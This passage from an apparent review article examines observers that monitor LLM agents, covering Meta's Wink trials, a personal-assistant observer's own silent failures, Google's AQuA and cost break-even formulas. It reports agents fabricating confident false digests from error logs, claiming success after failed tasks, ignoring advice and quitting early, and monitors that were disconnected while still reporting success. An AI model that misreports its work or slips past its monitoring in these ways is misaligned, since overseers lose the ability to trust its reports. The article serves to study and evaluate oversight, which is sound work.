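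An observer could avoid redundant advice if it could predict which errors would persist. Duan and colleagues adapted Wink's analysis to make this prediction, and it identified only 17% to 55% of the persistent errors, depending on the agent's model. A method they trained on past recoveries identified 59% to 75%. They didn't test whether better predictions lead to better interventions.

### Recovery after an intervention

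Meta's most striking figures come from 10,554 runs in which Wink intervened. For each run, a language model read the steps before the intervention, Wink's advice, and the next 15 steps. It counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress.

| Misbehaviour | Recovered, one intervention | Recovered, several interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% |
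| Tool-call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| Specification drift | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The 91% figure is high partly because of how the team grouped the runs. If the agent keeps misbehaving after the first intervention, Wink is likely to intervene again, which moves the run into the second column. The first column therefore contains a disproportionate number of runs in which the first intervention worked. The recovery rate across both columns is 85%.

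The team checked tens of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that about one in seven of its "recovered" verdicts was wrong (a precision of 85.7%). If they checked 35 such verdicts, for instance, the true precision could be from about 71% to 94%. The team call their recovery rates conservative because the judge counted unclear cases as not recovered. But false alarms raise the rates, since an agent that was doing nothing wrong can easily appear to have recovered.

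### Agents that recover without help

The biggest problem is that the recovery rates aren't compared with those of agents that Wink didn't advise. Agents often correct themselves, so some of the agents that Wink advised would have recovered anyway. Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered unaided from 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in Meta's prevalence data, recovered from 66% of its errors on desktop tasks. In *LH-Bench* (2026), coding agents corrected 70% of 590 errors themselves. They corrected over 85% when a compiler or similar tool reported exactly what was wrong, but only 17% when the problem was an ambiguous configuration signal. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful command-line runs had recovered from at least one error.

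Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of advice more directly in *Sentry*. Sentry is an observer that stores lessons from past recoveries and shows the agent a few relevant ones when it detects a similar failure. At 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice, the researchers split the run into two copies. One received the advice, the other continued without it, and Sentry did not intervene in either copy again. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the copies with advice and 33.5% of those without. The advice therefore added 27 percentage points, less than half of the recovery rate in the copies that received it.

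These results give a rough idea of Wink's effect. If a third of Meta's agents would have recovered alone, as in the Sentry experiment, an 85% recovery rate would mean a gain of about 51 points. If two-thirds would have recovered alone, as Sonnet 4.5 did on desktop tasks, the gain would be 19 points. Both comparisons are loose because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ.

An agent can also recover from one problem and still fail the task. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, but only 18% when they recovered from some, which was no better than when they recovered from none (21%).

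Yang and colleagues found a similar gap with ToolPulse, an observer that gives coding agents reminders or more detailed advice about their tool use. They ran three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks, with no help and with four kinds of assistance. After a justified intervention in a long unproductive stretch, the agents made a real change of approach 62% to 91% of the time, but the number of bugs they fixed stayed close to the baseline. Short reminders produced real changes at least as often as more detailed advice.

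### The shadow-mode comparison

Meta also ran a controlled experiment on live traffic. On a random share of the traffic, Wink inspected the agent every five steps but gave no advice. On another share, it inspected and intervened as usual.

| Group | Runs | Checks | Checks that found misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 711 | 3,864 | 18.6% |
| Detection and advice | 759 | 4,168 | 15.1% |

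Advice reduced the share of flagged checks by 3.5 percentage points, or just under a fifth. This is better evidence than the recovery rates because the detection-only group shows what happens without advice. The effect also appears much smaller than a "90% recovery rate" might suggest, although the two figures measure different things.

The team report a p-value of 0.00003, but their test treats every check as independent. Each run had about five checks, and an agent in trouble at one check is likely to be in trouble at the next. If checks within a run had a correlation of 0.4, the p-value would rise to about 0.01. It would stay below 0.05 until the correlation reached roughly 0.8, so the effect is probably real but less certain than the reported p-value implies.

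The same observer gave the reminders and measured the result. Since the harness adds each reminder to the trajectory, an earlier reminder may have led the observer to mark the problem as solved at its next check. An independent judge could have tested for this by reading the runs with the reminders removed.

The detection-only runs could also have provided the baseline that the recovery rates lack. They contain about 700 checks at which Wink detected misbehaviour but did not intervene. The team could have used the same judge to measure how often those agents recovered within 15 steps, but they don't report doing so.

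### Fifteen days of live traffic

In the main trial, the team split live traffic in half for 15 days and turned Wink on for one half. Unlike the other two results, this comparison includes measures that don't depend on a language model's judgement.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
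| Agent's running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The first three changes remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four measures. The percentage changes are relative. For example, the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, or about two fewer failures per thousand calls.

These averages include sessions in which Wink never intervened, so a small average change could reflect a larger benefit for the developers who needed help. If 29% of sessions had a problem and accounted for the entire saving, token use in those sessions would have fallen by about 18%, assuming that they normally use as many tokens as other sessions.

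The team don't report whether the code was better or whether developers completed more tasks. This makes the savings harder to interpret, because an agent that gives up early also uses fewer tokens. The fall in engineer interventions is more encouraging, since developers would presumably object to unfinished work. Interventions fell even though Wink sometimes prompted them. After advice about specification drift, some agents stopped to ask the developer what to do, which added a turn to the conversation. The team considered these interventions justified.

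The trial measures the average effect of having Wink, but not which interventions helped. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, propose randomising each intervention within a run. At every point where the observer could step in, the harness would record the history h and randomly give or withhold the advice. The effect at that point is

effect(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h]

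where Y(1) is the final outcome with the advice, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over runs with that history. By averaging this effect over all loops, or all tool-call failures, Meta could find out which class of misbehaviour is worth interrupting. Sawarni and colleagues used the method to test reviews of an agent's proposed tool calls and found that the effect varied greatly between types of action.

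### Whose tokens fell?

Meta's team don't say whether "tokens per session" includes the observer's tokens. If it doesn't, the 5.3% fall shows that the agent worked more efficiently, but not that the whole system did.

The difference could be large. An observer that reads the full trajectory every five steps makes one call for every five the agent makes, with a prompt of similar length. That would increase token use by roughly a fifth, several times the reported saving. Meta may have reduced this by shortening the trajectory or using a longer interval, since it reports the five-step interval only for the shadow-mode experiment.

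Wang and colleagues did count the observer's tokens when they tested their blocking version of Wink. When the observer inspected every five steps, total token use rose by more than a fifth. When it inspected every seven steps, total use fell by 6% on one coding agent and rose by 31% on the other. An observer can therefore save more tokens than it uses, but Meta's figure doesn't show that Wink did.

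### Why some agents did not recover

Four members of Meta's team read a random selection of runs and labelled why each agent had or hadn't recovered. They don't report how many runs they read.

| Reason for not recovering | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the advice | 37% |
| The agent ended the task too early | 22% |
| The editor, a tool or other machinery failed | 19% |
| The code had a difficult merge conflict | 11% |
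| The agent misjudged its own state | 11% |

Only about 15% of the runs with an intervention ended without recovery, most commonly because the agent ignored the advice. If the selection was representative, agents ignored the advice and failed to recover in around 6% of all runs with an intervention. Agents may have ignored some advice because it arrived late, since an agent that has moved on can reasonably treat a reminder about an earlier step as irrelevant, but the team didn't test this.

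Better advice would probably not have helped much with the mechanical failures, because the agent could not fix them by changing its approach. For the hardest cases, the team suggest an observer that escalates from a simple nudge to revising the whole plan.

Among the agents that recovered, 39% escaped from a loop, 26% benefited from a reminder of the original task with an updated plan, and 17% needed the right arguments for a tool. In one run, the agent's command for running tests failed until Wink told the agent to run a setup script first.

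### Wink outside Meta

Meta's team warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, because they based the classes of misbehaviour on their own developers' complaints. Ji and colleagues tested a version of Wink on four public benchmarks, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

| Benchmark | Measure | Agent alone | With Wink |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | Average reward, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
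| AppWorld (everyday apps) | Tests passed | 25.6% | 27.6% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | Issues solved | 20% | 18% |
| Mind2Web Replay (web navigation) | Steps completed | 42% | 37% |

Wink clearly helped with shopping, but the agent completed fewer steps with it in web navigation, so the same design can help on one kind of task and hurt performance on another. The difference on SWE-bench Lite was one issue out of 50. A small model may be much worse at diagnosing problems than the models Meta used, so these results are weak evidence of how Wink would perform with a stronger observer.

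## Reports from deployed observers, including their own failures

In Meta's trial, researchers could compare sessions with and without the observer. Most accounts of deployed observers come from their builders and have no such comparison, so readers can't tell how much the observer helped. But a builder who keeps good records can show how an observer itself fails over months of use, which short experiments rarely capture.

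*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wei Wu, 2026) is an unusually frank account of this kind. Wu, an independent researcher, owns and runs a personal-assistant system on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs do tasks such as summarising notes and papers, and the system sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord.

### How an error became an article

The observer grew out of failures that Wu (2026) had collected from the same system in *When Errors Become Narratives*. In one, a malformed character cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. The job wrote its log messages to the same stream as its results, so a file meant for interesting findings filled with lines such as "HTTP Error 400". Another model, asked to find themes in that file, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent the analysis out as a routine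 digest.

Wu calls this a "fail-plausible" failure, in which a system turns an internal error into fluent, false output. Four of the 22 incidents recorded over eight weeks were of this type. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, which kept passing through most of the incidents. A person reading the output as an ordinary user discovered about 70% of the incidents. Selection partly explains that share, because the collection excludes failures that the tests caught immediately.

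The most important repair for the invented crisis was a small change that sent the log messages to a separate stream, so that they could no longer reach the second model. An observer is a second line of defence against such failures when nobody has yet found the underlying fault.

### Five rules and a judge

The observer tries to automate part of what the human reader did. Once a day, an ordinary program applies five fixed rules to the system's recent output. Wu based the rules on past failures:

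| What the rule looks for | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Error codes or system warnings in text meant for the user | The invented Hugging Face crisis |
| Very certain wording attached to a weak source, such as a blog | Background material presented as established fact |
| Exact phrases from earlier fabrications | The announcement of a software release that never happened |
| Claims that ideas from different fields are essentially the same, with no label for the strength of the evidence | Flattering analogies presented as insights |
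| Repeated filler, or headings with nothing under them | A failed review job that sent leftover headings as its findings |

If a rule fires, a language-model judge reads the document. It considers whether the source material supports the facts, whether the text answers a question nobody asked, whether it treats system messages as outside news, and whether it resembles a report only in form. For long documents, the judge receives the beginning and end, with a note that the middle is missing.

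The judge has to quote its evidence word for word. A program searches the document for each quotation and discards any that it can't find. If none remain, the verdict changes to "clean". For example, if the judge objects to the words "Bad JSON" in a digest, the program can confirm that they are there. The search doesn't check whether the judge drew the right conclusion from a genuine quotation.

The observer is read-only, so it can't edit a document or repair the job that produced it. Wu adopted this rule after an audit tool that applied its own fixes caused three incidents. The observer runs inside an existing daily review job because a separate job would have needed its own schedule, status file and monitoring.

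Running the rules first saves model calls, since the observer makes none on a day when no rule fires. However, the judge never reads a document that passes all five rules unless someone turns on an option that is off by default. Wu hopes the judge will recognise new kinds of failure, but with that option off it can't find them in documents that pass the rules.

Outside evidence gives some support to simple text rules. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined agents that claim success after failing an airline, retail or telecom task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the five LLM judges it tested scored above 0.65 at detecting these claims. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks in the same domain, but only 0.69 in a domain it was not trained on. Simple detectors can beat a language model at recognising a familiar kind of failure,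 but they need examples from the setting where they will run.

### Known failures and new ones

Wu tested the five rules, without the judge, on 14 documents:

| Documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 6 | 6 |
| Normal output | 4 | 0 |
| New kinds of failure | 4 | 0 |

The way Wu sorted the documents almost guaranteed that the observer would catch all 6 known failures and none of the 4 new ones. The known failures were the incidents that had inspired the rules, and the new ones were cases nobody had designed a rule for. A case from another developer joins the first group if the rules catch it and the last group if they miss it. The scores therefore describe what the rules cover and can't be used to estimate how many future failures the observer would catch.

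One of the missed documents contained an invented conference acceptance. An observer could not have detected the invention from the wording alone, because a true announcement could have used the same words. It would have to check the source material or the conference's records, much as the critic in the refund example needed the current specification.

For each of the six known failures, Wu also turned off the rule that was supposed to catch it and ran the test again. Each time, the document passed unnoticed, which showed that the rule had been catching the failure. Wu calls this "sabotage" and introduced it after discovering that 67 earlier checks had been running an empty piece of code for months, because of a misnamed field, and reporting success every time. Any developer can use the same test to find checks that do nothing, and it takes little effort.

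The observer can detect only a minority of the system's failures. Wu labelled 24 past incidents by whether they left signs in the output that the observer reads. Three did, five did in part, and 16 did not, so even a perfect reader of the output could have caught at most eight. In one of the 16, nobody had added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran. In another, the operating system blocked a backup for 60 days.

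This seems to conflict with the finding that a person reading the output discovered 70% of the earlier incidents, or about 15 of 22. The likely explanation is that the person also noticed when something was missing, such as an analysis that had not arrived. A program that compares expected messages with delivered ones might catch several of these failures without a language model.

### Leaving shadow mode

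The observer began in shadow mode, where its verdicts appeared in a separate part of the daily review. In enforcing mode, its verdicts would lower the system's quality score and could alert a person. The people deciding whether to switch modes had also built the observer, so Wu borrowed preregistration, the practice in experimental science of committing to rules before seeing the data.

Wu set three conditions for the switch before reading the results from shadow mode:

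- No recurring type of false alarm remained unfixed.
- The observer had caught at least one real failure, or had raised no alarms at all.
- Days without alarms cost almost nothing in model calls.

Shadow mode exposed a false alarm on the first run, when the rule against repeated filler fired on star ratings, which about ten sources legitimately repeat in every entry. It would have recurred every day, so Wu changed the rule to ignore short rating fields. The observer then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July, without an alarm. It met all three conditions and moved to enforcing mode.

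These conditions protect users from false alarms, but they don't require the observer to detect failures. An observer that never read any documents would also have passed, because it would have raised no alarms and cost nothing. Wu accepted this risk because waiting for a real failure might have kept the observer in shadow mode indefinitely, and changing one setting could return it to that mode. With little effort, a developer could add a fourth condition by sending a planted bad document through the live system and checking that the quality score falls.

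A second set of rules, for analysing the enforcing period, defined which days counted, how to classify an alarm as true or false, and what to do if there were no alarms. A failure that a person found first would count as a miss for the observer. Wu says these rules were fixed before the period began but dates them 31 July, five days after the first day in enforcing mode. According to Wu, nobody had yet read the data from that period, and no alarm occurred, so the timing probably made no difference, though it would matter in a study with a closer result.

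### Twelve days without a verdict

The enforcing period was supposed to last 14 days. The analysis rules excluded the first day, because the software that recorded the observer's mode arrived partway through it, and the Mac was switched off for the last. On the remaining 12 days, the observer raised no alarms. Its precision is therefore undefined:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = 0 / 0

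The reporting rules, fixed in advance, prohibited presenting zero false alarms as perfect precision and required Wu to publish an uneventful period as a lack of evidence. The judge's accuracy is also unknown, because the offline test left it out and no rule called it during the 12 days.

The days without a verdict do provide some evidence about false alarms. Wu later counted another 56, up to 5 October, bringing the total to 94 with the 26 days in shadow mode and the 12 in the official period. If days are independent, this makes it unlikely that the five rules raise false alarms on more than about 3% of days.

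The silence is less reassuring about missed failures, because a person kept finding them. On 18 August, Wu noticed that a nightly summary had invented a credibility label and rated a social-media source higher than it deserved, both of which the observer had missed. Also in August, Wu found that the summaries were taking nearly all their citations from a single month. The first repair passed 22 new tests but only moved the bias from one end of the archive to the other, and again a person had to notice.

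Wu turned both discoveries into automatic checks. One compares credibility labels with the permitted list, and the other raises an alarm if a summary cites fewer than three different months or takes more than 80% of its dates from a single month. At present, a person finds each new kind of failure, and the observer then checks for it every day.

### When the observer failed

Wu recorded ten failures of the observer itself between its first deployment and early August. The total includes problems in the older daily review job, which later incorporated the five rules.

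The review job saved tokens by giving its language model only the first 2,000 characters of a document. The sample ended in the middle of a word, and the model reported that the document was cut off. A person found the mistake by opening the original, which was complete. Only the observer's copy was truncated.

Wu cites this episode as a reason for requiring word-for-word evidence, but that rule might not have prevented it. The model could have quoted the broken word, and a search would have found those letters in the full document. The observer now tells the judge that it has only a sample, which addresses the cause more directly.

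The observer's automatic tests ran on the same machine as the live system and wrote to the same history file. For about two months, they added around three fake failures a day to the record that Wu would use to judge the observer's reliability. Wu discovered the fake entries while gathering data to decide whether to take the observer out of shadow mode, then separated the tests from the live files.

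A setting in a configuration file was supposed to switch the observer from shadow mode to enforcing mode, but the script that started the observer never loaded that file, so changing the setting would have done nothing. Shadow mode had appeared to work only because it was the default. Wu found the fault by tracing the setting through the software before using it.

After that repair, the observer reported that its verdicts affected the quality score in enforcing mode. Each part of the software worked separately, but the verdicts were added to the list of problems after the scoring prompt had been written, so they could not change the score. A deliberate search of the code for hidden faults exposed this on the first day. The planted document suggested above would have revealed both this fault and the disconnected switch.

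The observer detected none of the ten failures by itself in normal operation. Searches of the code found five, a person questioning the observer's reports or tracing their data found three, and preparations for leaving shadow mode found two. In one of those three cases, the review job's model had mentioned an outdated warning, which led the person to the fault. So the observer depended on the human attention it was supposed to save. Wu doesn't report how many hours this took, so it is unknown whether the observer saved any work overall.

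Some of these failures also weaken the results. Another check in the daily review job looked for links that the system had analysed twice. In early July, it raised two false alarms that the system's list of used links had failed. The first duplicate dated from before the list existed, and Wu had already fixed the cause of the second. Between these errors, the check caught a real fault in the list. Both false alarms came during the 26 days described as "clean", a label based only on alarms from the five rules. For someone who receives the whole daily report, the false alarm rate was higher than zero.

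On 28 September, Wu found an eleventh failure that matters even more. When a source produced several sections on the same day, the observer read only the last one. The fault was present from the start, so the silent days in July and August include text that the observer never examined. Comparing the number of sections produced with the number read would have exposed it.

### AQuA

Google's Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA) looks for failures that recur across many sessions, whereas the observer in Wu's system examines each document by itself. According to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026), AQuA analyses sessions from agents in production, checks that a suspected pattern recurs, and investigates the cause using a snapshot of the deployed source code. Google released it as a reference implementation that other developers can adapt.

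AQuA runs after sessions have finished. Its findings help developers change the agent for later users, so a delay of hours or days does little harm. Looking at many sessions also helps distinguish recurring mistakes from one-off ones. ProbeAgent created new tasks to make this distinction, whereas AQuA can use existing sessions.

Access to the source code gives AQuA evidence that a transcript may lack. Suppose a travel-booking agent books a flight without asking the customer to choose a seat. The transcript shows the omission, but it may not show whether the agent ignored an instruction, never received one, or called a tool that skips the seat map. Each cause needs a different repair. AQuA needs a snapshot of the code that was running during the session, because developers may have changed it since.

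mabl's *A look inside our auto reliability agent pipeline* describes what happens without such access. mabl, a software-testing company, built an observer that reads everything in a completed session, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning, but cannot read the code. After monitoring it across thousands of sessions, mabl put its accuracy at detecting symptoms at about 100% but found it much less reliable at explaining their causes. mabl measured its own product, so the near-perfect figure deserves some scepticism. The contrast between symptoms and causes is more believable, since it matches the benchmark results on finding the step that went wrong.

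In a replay of 32 sessions, InfoQ reports, developers changed the agent's prompt and then compared the number of sessions with each problem:

| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bypassed seat selection | 15 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| The agent omitted dietary preferences | 7 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Reductions this large are unlikely to come from random variation alone, even with only 32 sessions. Unlike most diagnosis benchmarks, the replay also tests whether acting on the findings changes the agent's behaviour. It doesn't prove that AQuA identified the right cause, since a firm instruction in the prompt can compensate for a fault elsewhere. The two counts also don't show whether the new prompt caused other problems, such as asking about seats on flights that don't offer a choice.

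The replay doesn't show that developers needed AQuA to find these problems. If an agent bypasses seat selection in 15 of 32 sessions, a developer who reads five of them at random has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. For the dietary omissions, reading ten sessions gives a 95% chance. An observer that compares sessions would be far more valuable for a failure that occurs once in 200 sessions, because a person would have to read about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing it. A test on rare failures that also counted the false patterns AQuA reports would be more informative than this replay.

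### What a builder's report can establish

Wu's one well-documented case is enough to show that an observer can be disconnected while its reports look normal, and that its own tests can corrupt its records. Builders have little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so their accounts of failures are usually more credible than their accounts of successes. The original log listed only eight failures, and Wu added two more after comparing it with the history of code changes.

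Rates are much harder to establish from a single system. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the observer, also wrote the paper and labelled the incidents, with no independent annotators. Anyone can rerun the published test, but that would only confirm the results on the same 14 documents. Wu also acknowledges that repairs made during the study in response to earlier incidents probably made plausible failures rarer, which could explain part of the silence.

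Some builders' reports contain no measurements. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, quotes Anthropic engineers who assign a Claude agent to watch each component of a software system. They report that these agents notice subtle and new problems that ordinary alerts miss. The agents watch conventional software rather than other agents. Their report is a good reason to try the idea, but the quoted passage gives no count of problems found or false alarms.

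Better logs alone won't solve this. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) notes that current tools can already record most of what a coding agent does, but argues that researchers still don't know when such records can support a causal explanation or show that a correction improved the software. For AQuA, developers could randomly assign new sessions to the old or new prompt and compare all the failures, not just the two they set out to fix.

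The most useful addition to a quiet observer would be having a person read a random sample of the documents it passed. If the person read 30 and found no failures, the share of bad documents among those passed would probably be below 10%. Finding even one failure would give the developer a new case to learn from, and Wu's observer produced no such cases in 94 days of silence.

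## What coordination costs and when an observer pays for itself

An observer can catch real failures and still not be worth having, because the developer could spend the same money on a second attempt or a stronger agent.

### Costs in the studies so far

For each observer, the table shows the cost of a run as a multiple of the cost without an observer, and the change in the share of tasks solved.

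| Observer | Cost (agent alone = 1) | Measured in | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, Terminal-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.13–1.25 | Money | +5.9 to +9.5 points |
| Critic, SWE-bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.00–1.04 | Money | +3.9 to +6.6 |
| Rejection gates without a critic (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.48–1.76 | Money | +2.1 to +6.2 |
| Self-review of mathematics (Tanveer) | 3.3 | Tokens | +6 |
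| Review of mathematics by gpt-oss-20b (Tanveer) | 5.3 | Tokens | +12 |
| SupervisorAgent, GAIA (Lin and colleagues) | 0.70 | Tokens | 0 |
| LivePlan, three agents | 1.0–3.0 | Money | +5.5 to +15.2 |
| Cadence, two coding agents | 0.73 and 1.5 | Tokens | +25.3 and +15.7 |
| *Wink*, live traffic | 0.95 | Tokens, perhaps without the observer's | Not reported |

The multiple depends heavily on how much work the agent does. A mathematics answer took only 668 tokens, so any careful review would multiply the total. A coding run is far longer, and a critic that reads only the final changes adds little to it. An observer can also bring the multiple below 1 by shortening the run or reducing what the agent reads. SupervisorAgent also made token use more predictable, cutting its variance on GAIA's middle level by 63%.

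Token counts leave out prices and time. SupervisorAgent's runs, for example, took 37% longer. The table also omits engineering work, such as fixing the eleven faults in the observer on the personal-assistant system.

### Teams of agents on one task

The broadest measurements of coordination overhead come from teams of agents rather than observers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It covered 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every system had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

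| Architecture | How the agents work | Overhead | Average success | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns work and checks the results | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
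| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some discussion between agents | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The overhead percentages match the increase in turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralised team 27.7, which is 285% more. Kim and colleagues also describe the percentages as extra tokens, although they say all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens. Their figures for success per 1,000 tokens imply that a centralised team used about three times as many tokens as a single agent. Because these accounts of token use conflict, the effect on cost is unclear.

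The error-amplification factors estimate, from the record of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failure rates, since a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and no team could have failed 17.2 times as often. The average success rates show that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often. On average, the coordinator prevented most of the extra failures caused by dividing the work, but centralised teams still did no better than a single agent.

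The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, a centralised team with separate agents studying news, company filings and operations raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a crafting task in Minecraft, the same architecture lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting.

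### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops paying once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. They derive this from a regression, a statistical model of how success varies with the features of each system. In the regression, the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises, and reaches zero at

threshold = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

Here, 0.040 is the estimated effect of using more agents when the single-agent success rate is average, and 0.236 is how quickly that effect shrinks as that rate rises. The result is in standardised units, which the paper converts to about 45%.

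Both numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second was significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after adjusting for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the main term they cite shows only that teams also do better on tasks where a single agent does well.

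The regression explained 37% of the variation in held-out results. A simpler version with only model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measurements added almost no predictive power. Overhead had no statistically significant effect by itself (p = 0.61) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.21). This may be partly because the researchers gave each architecture one overhead figure for all benchmarks, which makes the effect of overhead hard to separate from other differences between architectures.

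They report that the model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. When they tested it on three newer models, it predicted the hybrid team every time, but the hybrid team was never the best.

The raw scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench fit the 45% threshold. When a single agent solved under 45% of the tasks, the best of the four teams beat it in all nine cases. When it solved 45% or more, a team beat it in only one of nine. However, each score covers just 20 tasks, and the best of four noisy team scores will often beat an unlucky single-agent score. It is safer to claim only that teams have less to add when one agent already does well.

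### Do these results apply to observers?

An observer leaves the whole task with the agent, so it avoids most of the losses from dividing a job and passing partial results around. The critic tested by Zhang and colleagues improved agents that already solved 55% of tasks on Terminal-Bench and 71% on SWE-bench. Their choice of tasks probably enlarged the gains, but the results are still evidence against using 45% as a cut-off for observers.

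Observers also need much less communication. If every agent can talk to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible links, or 28 for eight agents. One agent and its observer have one link, and four critics that report separately to the agent have four. Overhead like that of a hybrid team becomes a concern mainly if observers debate each other.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how token use changed with team size as teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising with team size, so an eight-agent team still used more than a smaller one. The researchers then designed a team with a central coordinator and restricted communication. It used about as many tokens as existing frameworks but took longer, probably because everything went through one component.

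### A theorem about checking

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a mathematical account of why a checking hub should limit errors. Suppose n agents each complete one part of a task and each makes an error with probability p. The amplification factor A is the failure rate of the combined result divided by p. Without a check,

A = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p ≤ n

If a hub catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d). If three agents each have a 10% error rate, the combined result fails 27.1% of the time. A hub that catches half of the errors lowers this to 14.3%.

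The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that one surviving error ruins the result, and that the hub catches the same share of errors in every part. It also treats every detected error as fixed and has no term for false rejections. These assumptions can make an observer look more useful than it would be in practice.

Banu warns against using the factors 17.2 and 4.4 to estimate n and d. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested usually had three working agents, so the theorem's limit would be 3, far below 17.2. The two papers agree only that checking reduces the spread of errors.

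For a single agent (n = 1), the theorem implies that an observer lowers the failure rate from p to p(1 − d), a reduction of p × d. A more realistic estimate has to include failed repairs and damage to correct work.

### The break-even point

The expected change in the success rate is

gain per task = w·d·r − (1 − w)·f·h

where

- w is the agent's error rate
- d is the share of its errors that the observer detects
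- r is the share of detected errors that the agent then repairs
- f is the share of correct work that the observer rejects
- h is the share of those false rejections that lead the agent to spoil the work.

Suppose that d = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.05 and h = 0.4. For every 100 tasks:

| Agent's error rate | Failures repaired | Correct results spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 1.0 | +14.0 |
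| 30% | 9.0 | 1.4 | +7.6 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

The observer is equally good in every row, but it helps the weaker agents and harms the strongest one. The gain is zero when

w = f·h / (d·r + f·h)

which is 6.25% here. If the false rejection rate doubles to 10%, the break-even error rate rises to 11.8%. It also rises if the observer detects fewer of a better agent's errors, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found for judges of code. With d = 0.4, break-even is at 9.1%. A developer who upgrades the agent should therefore measure all the rates again instead of changing only w.

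An observer that increases the number of solved tasks may still not be worth its cost. If it adds $0.10 per task, each additional solved task costs $0.10 divided by the gain in the share of tasks solved. That is $1.32 when the agent's error rate is 30% and $8.33 when it is 10%. In the critic experiment, a second round of review cost about $4.80 per additional solved task. Going from two rounds to four cost about $32 per additional solved task, and the half-point gain from those extra rounds could easily be due to chance.

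The formula counts all failures equally. If an agent can delete a customer's database, its developer may reasonably accept a few more unfinished tasks to prevent one deletion.

### Testing an observer on a small sample

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the formula with two rates. The recovery rate R is the share of failures that turn into successes when the observer is on, and the disruption rate D is the share of successes that turn into failures. In the terms above, R = d·r and D = f·h, so the observer helps when w > D / (R + D).

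Their experiments show that detecting failures accurately does not guarantee better results. They trained a small critic that, given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, could tell which was which about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower. GLM-4.7's rate was unchanged at best, and Qwen-3-8B's fell by at least two percentage points.

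The interruptions themselves seem to have done most of the harm. When the harness interrupted Qwen at random, about as often as the critic did, the agent scored 49%, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% with no interruptions. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. The critic predicted failure without saying what was wrong. More detailed warnings, written by the agent's own model, helped Qwen but made MiniMax worse.

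Vasudev and colleagues recommend first testing an observer on about 50 tasks, with and without interventions. In their trial on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Qwen failed 89% of tasks. They estimated R at 12% and D at 56%, so the observer should help when the agent fails more than 82% of tasks. On the full 202 tasks, the best of four versions raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

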